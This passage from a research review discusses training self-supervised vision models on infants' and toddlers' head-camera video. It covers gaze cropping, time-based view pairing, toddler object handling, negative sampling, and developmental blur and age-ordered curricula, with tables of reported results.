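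| Fine-grained | 33.8% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Instance | 64.7% | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Scenes | 44.3% | 42.7% | 43.0% |

Following the gaze added less than one point on every kind of test except instance recognition, where it added 4.2 points. That gain depended heavily on one of the three test sets, CORe50, which shows household objects against different backgrounds. Most of the improvement in fine-grained recognition came from cropping, and cropping to a centre square worked almost as well as cropping around the gaze.

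One reason may be that people tend to turn their heads towards what they look at, so the centre of the frame is already a fair guess at where their eyes point. The gaze-prediction model also favours the centre. To test whether real gaze would help more, the 2026 version compares models trained on the 45 hours of video with eye-tracking against models trained on samples of similar size and variety with predicted gaze. Recorded gaze was better by 0.5 to 1.8 points, which is close to the variation between samples. Better eye-tracking therefore seems unlikely to change the result much.

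#### How far apart the views should be

The next table shows the effect of the time window, again for ResNet-50 and squares 224 pixels wide. With a window of zero, both partners are altered copies of the same square.

| Longest gap between partners | ImageNet | Fine-grained | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 48.6% | 34.9% | 57.9% |
| 1 second | 50.2% | 37.7% | 64.4% |
| 2 seconds | 49.6% | 37.9% | 65.5% |
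| 3 seconds | 49.6% | 38.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 seconds | 48.9% | 36.7% | 66.8% |

(The 2025 version gives a window of 15 seconds for some results that the revision lists under 3 seconds. Fifteen frames last three seconds at five frames a second, which probably explains the difference.)

Pairing views across time improved instance recognition by as much as 9 points, far more than following the gaze did. It improved category recognition less, and it lowered category accuracy for a vision transformer, another common kind of network. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy fell from 50.4% with no gap between paired views to 49.9% with a gap of up to one second and 47.9% with a gap of up to five seconds, although its instance recognition still improved.

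In the cup example, only 4% of pairs three seconds apart would be valid, and training on them would probably have gone badly. A much larger share of the wearers' actual pairs must have been valid. Someone cooking may watch one pan for several seconds or keep looking back at it. A square 224 pixels wide also often has room for two neighbouring objects. Finally, the software drew partners from anywhere in the window, so most were less than three seconds apart.

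Pairs that span a saccade seem to cause some harm. In the 2026 version, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used the speed of the predicted gaze to divide the video into likely fixations, then allowed only pairs from the same fixation. All three kinds of object recognition improved compared with unrestricted pairing. Leaving out the pairs that span a saccade is safer than training the model to push their two views apart.

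#### Comparison with ordinary training

The whole-frame models in the first table also used pairs from different moments, unlike most earlier work on head-camera video. The 2026 version adds a comparison with the usual method, in which both images in a pair are altered copies of one whole frame. Compared with that method, gaze squares with a three-second window raised instance recognition from 59.0% to 67.0% and fine-grained recognition from 33.8% to 38.4%, but ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.6%. For the transformer, scene recognition fell from 44.5% to 39.8%.

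So gaze and time together help a model recognise a particular cup from a new angle much more than they help it recognise cups in general. Most of the concepts we want to compare with people's are categories, so this is a modest result for our question.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested whether their models represented objects as similar when they occur together. They used the THINGS pictures, but compared the models with statistics on which objects appear together in photographs, rather than with people's odd-one-out answers. The gaze-and-time recipe brought the transformer's representation closer to these statistics than the ordinary recipe did, by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of this gain came from pairing across time, and pairing whole frames across time did slightly better still. We would expect this if some pairs join a view of a cup to a view of a spoon. Such pairs might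 bring a model closer to people when they group things by where they belong, but further away when they group them by kind.

### Recorded gaze from toddlers

Yu and colleagues used a smaller video collection with eye-tracking throughout. It came from 38 toddlers, aged 12 to 24 months, and their caregivers, who played with the same 24 toys for about 12 minutes. From each frame they cut a square 14 degrees wide and trained a model to match squares close together in time. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the toy in labelled pictures from the same recordings.

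| Part of the frame | Toddlers' video | Adults' video |
|---|---|---|
| Square at the recorded gaze point | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Square fixed at the wearer's average gaze point | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Square at a new random point in each frame | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Largest crop, at the average gaze point | 78.4% | 76.3% |

As with Ego4D, most of the benefit came from cropping to a small central area, and following the eyes added a little more. The test pictures were also crops around the gaze, which may have favoured the models trained on such crops. The test used the same toys as training, so it doesn't show whether the model could recognise a new toy car as a car.

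The result for random points helps explain why random cropping works on web photographs. A photographer usually points the camera at something, so two random crops often show parts of the same thing, whereas two random crops from a toddler's view of a playroom often show different things.

Yu and colleagues also varied the time between paired views, from a thirtieth of a second to three seconds. Accuracy was highest at 1.5 seconds for toddlers' views, while any gap longer than the shortest lowered accuracy for adults' views. The toddlers looked for longer at toys they were holding, which would keep more of their pairs on one object.

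The adult result seems to conflict with the one from Ego4D, where a gap of a second or more helped in most tests. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the conflict. In the play sessions, many toys were within reach and the test was to tell those same toys apart, so pairing views of two different toys made it harder for the model to learn the distinction being tested. ImageNet rarely tests the difference between two objects that were next to each other in the Ego4D footage. The Ego4D squares also covered a larger share of the frame. A time window that works well for one kind of footage may therefore work poorly for another, so researchers should choose it separately for each.

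### More realistic models of the retina

A square crop discards everything outside it, while real peripheral vision keeps a coarse version. *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two imitations of the fovea as Wang and colleagues, blur and magnification, and adds pairing across time. The scores below are for a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained with a version of Chen and colleagues' method.

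| Change to each image | Toddlers' gaze video | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.8% |
| Blur growing outwards | 85.2% | 61.3% |
| Magnification | 86.9% | 63.4% |
| Both | 86.5% | 64.1% |

The differences on the toddlers' video are smaller than the variation between training runs. Magnification helped more on CORe50, where the objects look smaller. It also helped slightly with toys against a plain black background, where there was nothing to ignore, so part of the benefit seems to come from making the object bigger. A network trained with labels also gained from magnification, which makes it less likely that magnification has a special role in learning from views.

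Blauch and colleagues built a more faithful retina, with sampling points that become gradually sparser away from the centre. Their networks sampled each 256-by-256-pixel photograph at 4,096 points, and were more accurate on ImageNet when the points were moderately concentrated at the centre than when they were spread almost evenly. This shows that a fovea makes efficient use of a limited number of points, but the networks learned from labels, so the experiment did not test how a fovea would affect self-supervised learning.

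### Predicting the next fixation

The work described so far treats a saccade to a different object as a problem. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) used such saccades to train networks to predict a representation of what the eyes would see next. A network given a view of a beach could learn to expect sky next, without having to represent beach and sky as the same thing.

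The researchers used a model of human eye movements to generate sequences of seven fixations on photographs of everyday scenes, and cut out a small square at each fixation. An existing network, trained on ImageNet without labels, turned each square into a list of numbers. A new network then predicted the next square's list from the current one. Some versions also had a memory of earlier fixations or were given the direction of the saccade, the eye movement between fixations.

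Thorat and colleagues then used a form of RSA to compare the networks with brain scans of eight people who had looked at 515 other scenes. The best version had a memory but no information about saccade direction. In the higher visual areas that process objects and scenes, it matched the brain better than any other model they tested, including versions of the same network trained to predict captions or name objects. Human-like fixations also gave a better match than less realistic ones.

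This is the only one of these gaze experiments that compares a model with people directly, and its result favours human-like eye movements. However, it measures how similarly the brain and the model represent whole scenes, which may have little to do with whether a model groups cups with teapots. The network also started from a representation pretrained on ImageNet with random crops and recolouring. When Thorat and colleagues trained that part on the fixations as well, they found no meaningful match with the brain, perhaps because they had only about 115,000 photographs.

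Giving the network the direction of each saccade improved its predictions but often worsened its match with the brain. Thorat and colleagues suggest that without the direction, a network has to learn which things generally occur together, which may be closer to what the scans measured.

### Movements within a fixation

Very little work has tested whether drift and microsaccades help a model learn, and no published study seems to use them to create positive pairs. Schaumlöffel and colleagues write that "fixational eye movements" supported learning, using the term for pairs of frames taken at least a fifth of a second apart within one fixation. Their head-camera video can't show drift because the camera moves with the head, not the eyes.

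The closest studies have other aims. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) adds small random shifts to a classifier's input images to make the classifier harder to fool, and cites microsaccades as the inspiration. *Motor-related signals support localization invariance for stable visual perception* describes a model that uses signals about eye movements to classify parts of a scene consistently as the image shifts.

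Biologists also disagree about whether drift helps with seeing fine detail. *Bayesian Dynamical Modeling of Fixational Eye Movements* describes it as beneficial, presumably because it turns differences across space into changes over time. *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* also reports the opposing argument, that drift makes fine detail harder to recover because averaging a moving image over time blurs it.

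Drift may be a poor source of pairs, because two views half a degree apart are almost identical, and Wang and colleagues found that a network learns nothing useful when matching is too easy. Drift might still teach a model to ignore tiny shifts, or help it if the learning rule used the changes between views. A researcher could test this fairly easily by training a model on views from a small window that moves over high-resolution photographs along recorded drift paths, then comparing it with a model trained on still windows.

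## Selecting views of objects that toddlers hold and turn

Cropping around the gaze removes clutter, but the far side of a cup comes into view only if the cup or the viewer moves. Toddlers handle objects for a third to a half of their waking time, according to estimates cited in *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* (Pereira, Endejan and Smith, 2026). A researcher who could find those moments in a long recording would have many views of the same object from different sides, without labels.

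Much of what we know about how toddlers view the objects they hold and turn comes from the psychologists Linda Smith, Chen Yu, Karin James and their colleagues, who gave toddlers toys and put cameras and eye trackers on their heads.

### What toddlers see when they play

Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018), in *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, recorded 26 toddlers, aged 15 to 24 months, playing with their parents among 24 toys on the floor. Toddlers and parents all wore cameras and eye trackers. A toy usually took up less than 10% of the camera's view when a parent looked at it, but was much larger, often more than 20%, when a toddler did. Toddlers are closer to the floor, have shorter arms and may bring toys nearer to their faces.

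Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, report that younger infants, at 8 to 10 months, often have a cluttered view. Infants of that age can reach for a toy, but they can't sit steadily enough or use their hands well enough to turn it over, and they mostly want to put it in their mouths. After the first birthday, one object sometimes dominates the view for long stretches.

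Toddlers' views are also more varied than their parents'. Bambach and colleagues compared pairs of views of the same toy, using a measure that changes when the toy turns. Parents' views were mostly alike, while toddlers had many similar pairs but also more very different ones than their parents did.

Toddlers favor some views over others. Pereira and colleagues gave 90 children, aged 12 to 38 months, up to four simple objects, one at a time. The researchers took one frame per second, 3,664 in all, and worked out how the child was holding the object in each. The object's longest axis was within 10° of side-on in 37% of frames, compared with the 17% (the sine of 10°) expected if children held objects at random angles. Children also preferred to hold the long axis level or upright. It was within 10° of horizontal in 20% of frames and within 10° of vertical in 15%, compared with about 11% for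 each by chance. So a toddler with a bottle often looks at its full length and rolls it around its long axis.

The way toddlers hold objects explains part of this preference. The children used both hands in 65% of the coded frames, and two-handed holds showed the object's full length more often than one-handed holds (40% against 32%). But in an earlier study, James and colleagues put objects inside transparent spheres, which made every view equally easy to hold, and the preference became stronger. Toddlers therefore seem to choose these views partly for how they look.

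In 1978, David Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed that the visual system describes an object's shape relative to its longest axis, and that views showing this axis at full length are the most useful. Toddlers' preferences fit this proposal, but nobody has tested whether the preferred views help them learn shapes. The four objects were simple and symmetrical, so the preference may be weaker for a less regular object such as a teapot. Still, rendering objects from random angles produces a different set of views from the one toddlers see.

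### Varied views and later vocabulary

If varied views help children learn about objects, children who create more variety might learn object names faster. Slone, Smith and Yu (2019), in *Self‐generated variability in object images predicts vocabulary growth*, tested this with 22 infants aged 15 months, who played with a parent and six unfamiliar objects for about six minutes. Whenever an infant looked at an object, software outlined the visible part and measured the angle of its longest direction in the image. The researchers sorted the angles into 12 bins and measured their spread by entropy:

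$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{12} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of frames in bin $i$. An infant who saw objects at only one angle would score 0, and one who saw every angle equally often would score $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$. The average for objects the infants were handling was 3.37.

By 21 months, the infants had gained an average of 83 object names, according to their parents. Infants with more varied views gained more. An infant one standard deviation above average in entropy (0.23) would be expected to gain about 19 extra names. Neither the time infants spent handling objects nor the size of the objects in view predicted how many names they gained.

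However, Slone and colleagues note that more advanced infants may both handle objects in more informative ways and learn more words, without one causing the other. The sample is also small, and one infant's entropy was 2.57, about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. A single case that extreme can change a regression line considerably.

The study also doesn't show that infants have to create the variety themselves. Variety in the views of objects the infants weren't handling did not significantly predict vocabulary, but that estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as the one for handled objects. Slone and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some infants turn objects themselves and others passively see equally varied views. That experiment would still measure word learning, which is only indirectly related to whether a child groups cups with teapots.

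### A few objects, seen very often

In 2017, Elizabeth Clerkin and colleagues counted the objects in 8.5 hours of mealtime video from eight infants, aged about 8 to 10 months. A small set of objects accounted for nearly a third of everything they counted, and children tend to learn the names of these objects early.

In *Quantifying infants’ everyday experiences with objects*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025) extended this to all 868 hours of the first BabyView release. They ran an automatic detector on one frame per second, about 3.2 million frames, to find objects named on a standard vocabulary checklist. The distribution was again highly skewed, with chairs and toys very common and penguins rare, so the pattern is not specific to mealtimes. The frequencies also differed between children and changed with age.

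Children again tended to learn words for common sights earlier, but this link disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for how often children hear each word and how concrete it is. Seeing cups often may help a child learn "cup", but these data don't separate that effect from the effect of hearing the word often.

These counts also don't measure which objects children handle. For example, a chair is in view for much of the day, but a toddler rarely turns one over.

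The skew also exists within categories. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, identified individual cups, spoons, tables and other objects in 87 mealtimes from 14 infants. On average, the most common object accounted for 48% of an infant's sightings of its category, and the top three accounted for 78%. An infant's idea of a cup might therefore come mostly from one sippy cup, seen upright, upside down and half hidden.

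Ramirez and colleagues tested how such narrow experience affects learning by training networks on labelled images. For each of six categories, including cars and chairs, they rendered views of six objects. One training set gave every object an equal share of the views, and the other gave 35% of them to a single object. Networks trained on the uneven set were slightly better at recognising new objects from the same categories. The same was true for animal faces, and for all three networks tested. The average advantage was about 3.8 points.

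The experiment with rendered objects used the same six objects per category in both sets, so it shows that repeating one of them does no harm, but not that six objects are better than sixty. The skew was also milder than the infants' average of 48%. The result is a reason for someone training on head-camera video to keep repeated views of a favourite cup.

### Training on toddlers' and parents' views of the same toys

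Bambach and colleagues used their play sessions to test whether toddlers' views are better training data than their parents' views. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet and used labeled frames to train it to name the 24 toys. They trained one version on frames of toys that toddlers were looking at and another on frames of toys that parents were looking at. They then tested both versions on 3,072 clean photographs of the same toys, taken from many angles against a black background.

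The toddler-trained networks did better at every crop size, from 30° to 70° across. The toys, room and occasion were the same for both, but object size and variety changed together, and the toddlers supplied about a fifth more frames. In a further experiment, networks trained on more diverse toddler views did better than those trained on less diverse ones, so variety seems to account for some of the advantage.

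In *Active Object Manipulation Facilitates Visual Object Learning*, Tsutsui, Zhi and colleagues (2019) divided the toddlers' frames by who was holding the toy. They used 1 to 50 training images of each toy, and a network trained on ImageNet matched each test photograph to the most similar training image. Images of toys in someone's hands worked better for training than images of toys on the floor, which also looked smaller. Whether the child or the parent held the toy made no significant difference, although toys looked larger on average when the child held them, so size can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can probably use images of both kinds of handling, even though only the infants' own handling predicted vocabulary in Slone and colleagues' study.

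The toddlers' advantage is much smaller in self-supervised learning. When Yu and colleagues trained models on small crops around the gaze in similar play sessions, the models trained on toddlers' video scored only about one point higher than those trained on adults'. Models trained on whole recordings from children and adults also score similarly. Toddlers may therefore provide better views during play without providing better video overall.

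All of these play-session tests used the toys from training, so none of them tested whether a model could recognise new ones.

### Pairing successive views of a handled object

The experiments with labels show which images are useful, but not what happens when a model has to learn from the toddler's own rule that whatever stays in her hands is one thing. Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022) tested this rule in *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning* by pairing each image with the next one in the sequence.

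They began with a simulated house, in which an artificial agent played with about 4,000 toys from 105 categories. Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time, whereas the statistics of real head-camera video are hard to control, as *Caregiver Talk Shapes Toddler Vision* (2023) points out. The agent could turn a toy around its vertical axis, move it nearer or farther, or turn its own body so that the toy appeared against a different background. The researchers tested the model on toys it had never seen.

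They compared three ways of making a positive pair:

- an image and the next image in the sequence
- an image and a copy that software had cropped, recoloured and sometimes flipped
- an image and an altered copy of the next image

In nearly all comparisons, the original images came from the same play, so the methods differed only in what the model treated as equivalent. Category recognition improved considerably when the model treated the next view as equivalent, in addition to the versions of the image changed by software. Turning the toy helped the model generalise to new shapes, and changing the background helped it ignore the room. The researchers then checked these findings on real video of people handling objects, from the CORe50 and ToyBox collections.

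This is good evidence that models learn something from views of handled objects that they don't learn from software edits. It also fits the theory, since turning a toy makes the viewpoint vary more within a pair of images, and moving to a new place makes the background vary more. But in some settings the simulated toy could turn by any angle up to a full circle between two images, which is probably much faster than a toddler turns a cup.

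The CORe50 experiment also used information that a child might not have. To imitate walking around with an object, the researchers sometimes paired views of the same object from two separate recordings, which requires knowing in advance that both recordings show the same object. A toddler who carries a cup from the kitchen to the garden can tell it is the same cup by watching it all the way, but one who finds the cup in the garden has to recognise it.

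*Embodied vision for learning object representations* (2022), an earlier simulation of toddler play, found that toddler-like views improved recognition in both familiar and new surroundings. It attributed this partly to the model learning less about the background, which is less prominent when a toy is close.

The comparisons changed the following things:

| Comparison | What differed | Better for recognition |
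|---|---|---|
| Toddlers' and parents' views (Bambach and colleagues) | Object size, variety of views, number of frames | Toddlers' views |
| More and less diverse toddler views (Bambach and colleagues) | Variety of views | More diverse views |
| Held and unheld toys (Tsutsui and colleagues) | Hands, object size | Held toys |
| Child-held and parent-held toys (Tsutsui and colleagues) | Who held the toy, object size | No significant difference |
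| Pairs with and without turning (Aubret and colleagues) | Viewpoint within a pair | With turning |
| Pairs with and without a change of place (Aubret and colleagues) | Background within a pair | With a change of place |

None of these experiments compared a model's groupings with people's.

### Finding handling in long recordings

Researchers who want to train a model on toddlers handling objects first have to find those moments in home video. The footage should come from children past their first birthday, and the camera has to capture their hands, which BabyView's does and SAYCam's often doesn't. A hand detector is an easy first filter. Smith and Slone report that when one- and two-year-olds have other people's hands in view, those hands are touching an object more than 85% of the time.

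The next step is to detect the object and keep stretches in which it stays in contact with a hand, near the centre of the frame and reasonably large. Eye-tracking isn't essential, because about 80% of young children's gaze during toy play falls within 20° of the centre of a head camera's image, according to work that Pereira and colleagues cite. They also mention three seconds as a common minimum for sustained attention, which would be a sensible minimum length for each stretch. Children can touch an object without turning it, so the researcher should also check that the object's appearance changes.

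Automatic detection works much better with known toys. Bambach and colleagues trained a detector on about 1,200 labelled frames, and it correctly identified the toy at least once during 97% of the toddlers' looks. In BabyView's recordings from ordinary homes, only about 71% of Yang and colleagues' detections were correct. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a laboratory that Yu has since built as an apartment, with nearly 30 cameras in the ceiling and walls. Families' recordings lack these extra angles, so a sample of episodes is worth checking by hand.

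### Choosing the pairs

Pairing frames by time alone can join frames from different episodes, especially when the episodes are short. In a stretch of $T$ seconds on one object, a share $(T-1)/T$ of the frames have a partner one second later in the same stretch. Toddlers in the session with 24 toys looked at a toy for 1.86 seconds on average, and for a look of that length the share is 46%. In Pereira and colleagues' sessions, with one object at a time, the average stretch was 15.8 seconds, which gives 94%. If we cut the video into episodes first and pair frames only within them, we can use longer gaps, which give the object time to turn.

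Negatives need as much care as positives. Suppose that the similarity of two views is the sum of an object part, $a$, and a room part, $b$. If every negative comes from the same room as the positive pair, the room part cancels out of the InfoNCE share:

$$p = \frac{e^{(a_0+b)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} e^{(a_i+b)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{a_0/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} e^{a_i/\tau}}$$

The model then gains nothing by encoding the room, or by encoding the hand if the same child holds every object being compared. Similarities between real images don't separate cleanly into object, room and hand, but choosing negatives from the same child and room should still make the room and hand less useful as shortcuts.

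Toddlers handle a few everyday objects much more often than others, which makes this harder. If one sippy cup appears in 5% of handling frames, a random set of 255 negatives for a view of that cup will contain about 13 other views of it, and training will push them away from the positive pair. A researcher could reduce this problem by taking few frames from each episode and leaving out negatives that look very similar to the cup.

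Training a model to represent all of a cup's views similarly may also discard information about the cup's angle, which the networks that best match people and monkeys seem to keep. *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* (2024) describes a method that also uses the action that turned the object, which might help the model keep that information.

### Recognising failures

An average accuracy score can hide what the model has actually learned. Some simple tests are more informative:

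- **The room:** Train one linear probe to identify the object and another to identify the place, as Aubret and colleagues did. If the place is easy to read and the object isn't, the model has learned the room.
- **The hand:** Compare a held cup with an empty hand in the same pose, and with the same cup on a table. If the model represents the held cup as more similar to the empty hand, it has learned the hand.
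- **Neighbouring toys:** Check whether the model confuses toys that the child often picked up one after another. This suggests that some pairs crossed from one object to the next.
- **One particular cup:** Test cups from other homes, against new backgrounds. If the model recognises the child's sippy cup from every side but not a new mug, it has learned an object without learning the category.

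## Ordering images by age and starting with blurred vision

Infants see very poorly at first, but a head camera records frames that are just as sharp and colourful on a two-month-old as on an adult. A model trained on these frames therefore starts with better vision than the child had. Some researchers have corrected for this by degrading the images early in training, and others have put infants' footage in order of age.

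### How an infant's view changes

Newborns' acuity is usually below 20/600, according to *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025). Someone with 20/600 vision has to be 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal vision sees from 600 feet. Acuity improves to the adult standard of 20/20 over the first few years. According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), an adult can make out about 450 pairs of light and dark stripes on an object that fills 15° of the view, roughly the size of a parent's face from 60 cm away, while someone with 20/600 vision can make out about 15.

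Lu and colleagues combined decades of measurements of acuity, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25. On their scale, colour sensitivity starts at 0% of the adult level. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to tell slightly different shades apart, matures more slowly than acuity. Infants also seek out images that suit their eyesight. AIhub's *NeurIPS2023 invited talk Linda Smith on young humans and self generated experience* (2024) reports that infants under five months prefer high-contrast patterns with few edges.

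The scenes in front of infants change too. Researchers at Indiana University describe the earliest months as slowly changing views of faces, ceilings and other large, stable things. Sitting, reaching and crawling then bring faster-changing and more varied views of objects. A 2016 study of 143 hours of head-camera video, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that infants see fewer faces and more hands as they get older. *Infant egocentric scene statistics are simpler than adult egocentric and canonical natural scenes* reports that scenes are simplest in the first year, with few edges and a narrow range of colours, and that brightness and contrast peak at 12 to 24 months.

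### Early blur and children born with cataracts

In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that blurred vision in infancy helps the visual system develop. A baby who can't see fine details has to tell faces apart by comparing widely spaced features, such as the eyes and the mouth. Her neurons would then learn to combine information over large areas, and might keep doing so after her vision sharpened.

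Some of the evidence comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens until surgeons remove them. The rest of the visual system matures in the meantime, so these children's first clear images are sharper than a newborn's. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that the children can later tell faces apart by local features but fail to notice changes in how the features are arranged. Those whose sight began with mature colour receptors also do markedly worse at recognising greyscale images than colour ones.

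However, these children missed months of ordinary vision as well as the early blur. The first three or four months of life are a sensitive period in which disrupted vision can cause lasting problems, so the lack of ordinary vision alone might explain the results.

Researchers can remove the early blur from a network's training without changing anything else. Vogelsang and colleagues trained a network to recognise faces, starting with blurred pictures. Raj and Gandhi report that its units responded to larger areas of the image and that it recognised faces better. *Blurry Beginnings Shape Brain's Visual Pathways*, from Neuroscience News, describes later work by members of the same group. Networks that started with blurred, nearly colourless images developed units that respond to coarse detail and only weakly to colour. These units resemble cells in the magnocellular pathway, one of the brain's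 main visual routes. Networks trained on sharp colour images from the start did not develop this separate group of units.

### A schedule based on age

Lu and colleagues call their method the developmental visual diet. It assigns each pass through the training images to an age $t$ in months, then changes every image in three ways:

1. It blurs the image to match acuity at that age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.
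2. It breaks the image into waves of different widths and deletes the weak ones, to imitate low contrast sensitivity.
3. It mixes the image with a greyscale copy, using more of the colour version as the simulated child gets older.

The second step deletes waves that are weaker than

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the image, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$, from 0 to 1. The researchers set $\beta$, which controls how severe the loss is at birth, and $\lambda$, which controls how fast it fades. If $\beta$ is 1/10,000 and $C_t$ is zero, the newborn's image keeps only waves with at least a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. When $C_t$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the image keeps every wave.

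The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with labels and tested it on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The table shows its shape scores. Adults score about 96% and four-year-olds 90%. With fewer months per pass, the model gets more training on immature vision.

| Training | Months per pass | Shape score, 280,000 images | Shape score, 1.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
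| Ordinary | None | 32% | 34% |
| Favouring accuracy | 4 | 73% | 70% |
| Balanced | 2 | 82% | 83% |
| Favouring shape | 1 | 94% | 90% |

On the larger collection, the version favouring accuracy recognised 65.0% of objects, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training, while the balanced version scored 4.3 points lower than ordinary training. The balanced version also raised the shape score in eight other network designs and in models trained with two self-supervised methods.

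The results reflect the researchers' choices as well as infant biology. Lu and colleagues tried various values of $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the months per pass on the smaller collection and picked one version for its high shape score, so its closeness to the human score there is partly due to selection. But they reused the settings on the larger collection without further tuning, so the gain itself is not an accident of one dataset. They also describe their contrast step as an approximation, because measured thresholds differ between infant studies and may reflect more than vision.

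They then trained networks with only some of the three changes. Contrast alone gave a shape score of 73%, compared with 85% for all three. Acuity alone gave 41%, and acuity with colour gave 44%, so blur, the focus of most earlier work, contributed rather little on its own. Lu and colleagues think the strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while the weak ones carry texture, even among the coarser waves that survive blurring. Each score comes from a single training run, but the difference between contrast and acuity is very large.

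The balanced network was also more robust. It was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on pictures heavily degraded by noise, blur or bad weather.

### Whether the order matters

One objection is that degraded images might be useful at any point in training, not only at the start. Engineers already blur and recolour training images at random, without relying on any theory of how infants develop.

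The two kinds of blur should have different effects in self-supervised learning. If software blurs the two images in a positive pair by different amounts, the model learns to ignore fine detail. If both images are equally blurred because the simulated child is young, the fine detail is missing and the model has to match them by other features.

Ordinary augmentation doesn't explain Lu and colleagues' result, because their ordinary network also trained on randomly blurred and greyscaled images and had a shape score of only 34%. To test whether the order mattered, they trained another network with the acuity, contrast and colour values shuffled in time, so that it saw the same range of degradation without any progression. The network trained in order of age made more shape choices than this one, particularly in the middle and later parts of training.

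Raj and Gandhi's experiment gives less support for starting with blur. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and tested them on photographs with 15 kinds of damage.

| Training images | Error on damaged photographs |
|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 24.6% |
| Blurred at first, then 20% blurred | 17.6% |
| 20% blurred throughout | 18.0% |
| Blurred at first, then all sharp | 23.5% |
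| Sharp at first, then increasingly blurred | 36.0% |

Mixing in blurred pictures throughout gave about 94% of the benefit, while starting with blur and then dropping it gave only 15%. Raj and Gandhi conclude that the early blur helps, but the difference between errors of 17.6% and 18.0% is too small to support this. In another of their comparisons, the same blur-first method had an error of 18.8%. Blurring first also raised the error on undamaged photographs from 5.4% to 6.6%.

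The last row of the table is a weak control because a network that finishes training on blurred images is at a disadvantage when tested on sharper ones, whether or not early blur is useful. Shuffling is a better control because it keeps the same images and changes only their order.

Cai and colleagues used both controls with self-supervised learning. They trained on videos that circle an object, starting with blurred and nearly grey frames and pairing frames from neighbouring angles. They measured errors on damaged pictures as a percentage of the errors made by AlexNet, an older network. When they changed only the colour, the score was 84.8% for grey to colour, 87.3% for the same images shuffled, 90.8% for full colour throughout and 94.1% for colour to grey. A little over half of the gain over full colour therefore came from including greyish images, and the rest came from their order. Combining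 blur, colour and neighbouring frames lowered the score much further, to 72.0%.

They then applied this training to about 35,000 frames from the SAYCam child S, using it as a warm-up for the first 30% of the training time and ordinary augmentation for the rest. One model recognised 63.0% of the things in the child's home after the ordered warm-up, 56.3% after a shuffled warm-up and 54.9% after standard training. The standard model was also trained without pairs of neighbouring frames, so the shuffled model is the fairer comparison.

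But the shuffled models sometimes trained badly, which exaggerates the benefit of order. On videos of 50 kinds of object, one shuffled model reached 16.8% accuracy and the ordered version reached 80.2%. Standard training, with no infant stage, reached 80.4%.

### Infant footage in order of age

The experiments described so far degrade images to imitate younger eyes. The other approach keeps the images sharp and changes the order of the footage. Jiang and colleagues trained in chronological order but left open whether the order itself helps. Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, using about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months.

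Their main model learned by filling in hidden parts of 16-frame clips. It trained in three equal stages, with the age groups ordered from youngest to oldest, reversed or mixed. A fourth version began with adults' footage and then used the two older groups. In one test, the researchers used each model to find the clip most similar to a given YouTube clip, then checked whether both showed the same one of 101 actions.

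| Order of footage | Correct after stage 1 | Correct after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest to oldest | 19.3% | 24.2% |
| Mixed | 12.5% | 22.8% |
| Adults, then older infants | 12.3% | 21.7% |
| Oldest to youngest | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| None (untrained network) | 10.7% | 10.7% |

The first stage of training accounts for most of the pattern. After training on the oldest infants' video, the model was no better than an untrained one. It began to learn when trained on the youngest infants' video. By the end of training, developmental order was only 1.4 points ahead of mixed order.

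Order seems to affect mainly the speed of learning. It mattered less when the researchers trained for longer. When they used a training algorithm that handles difficult data better, the developmental and reversed orders ended with similar accuracy at recognising toys. The advantage was also smaller in two other self-supervised models, which paired frames 10 to 30 seconds apart.

Sheybani and colleagues also tested why the youngest infants' footage helps. They first measured how complex the motion was in small patches of video. For the youngest infants, 12 basic patterns accounted for 95% of the variation, compared with 33 for the oldest. Still patches showed no such difference. They then repeated the training using single frames, frames with a similar share of edges, or both controls together. Each control greatly reduced the gap between training in developmental order and in reversed order.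 The benefit therefore seems to come from slow, simple images, which researchers could also look for in older people's footage.

### Shape preference and human concepts

Classifying images by shape is a human-like preference, but a small part of having human-like concepts. Relying on shape might even make some groupings worse, for example by putting oranges with tennis balls instead of with bananas.

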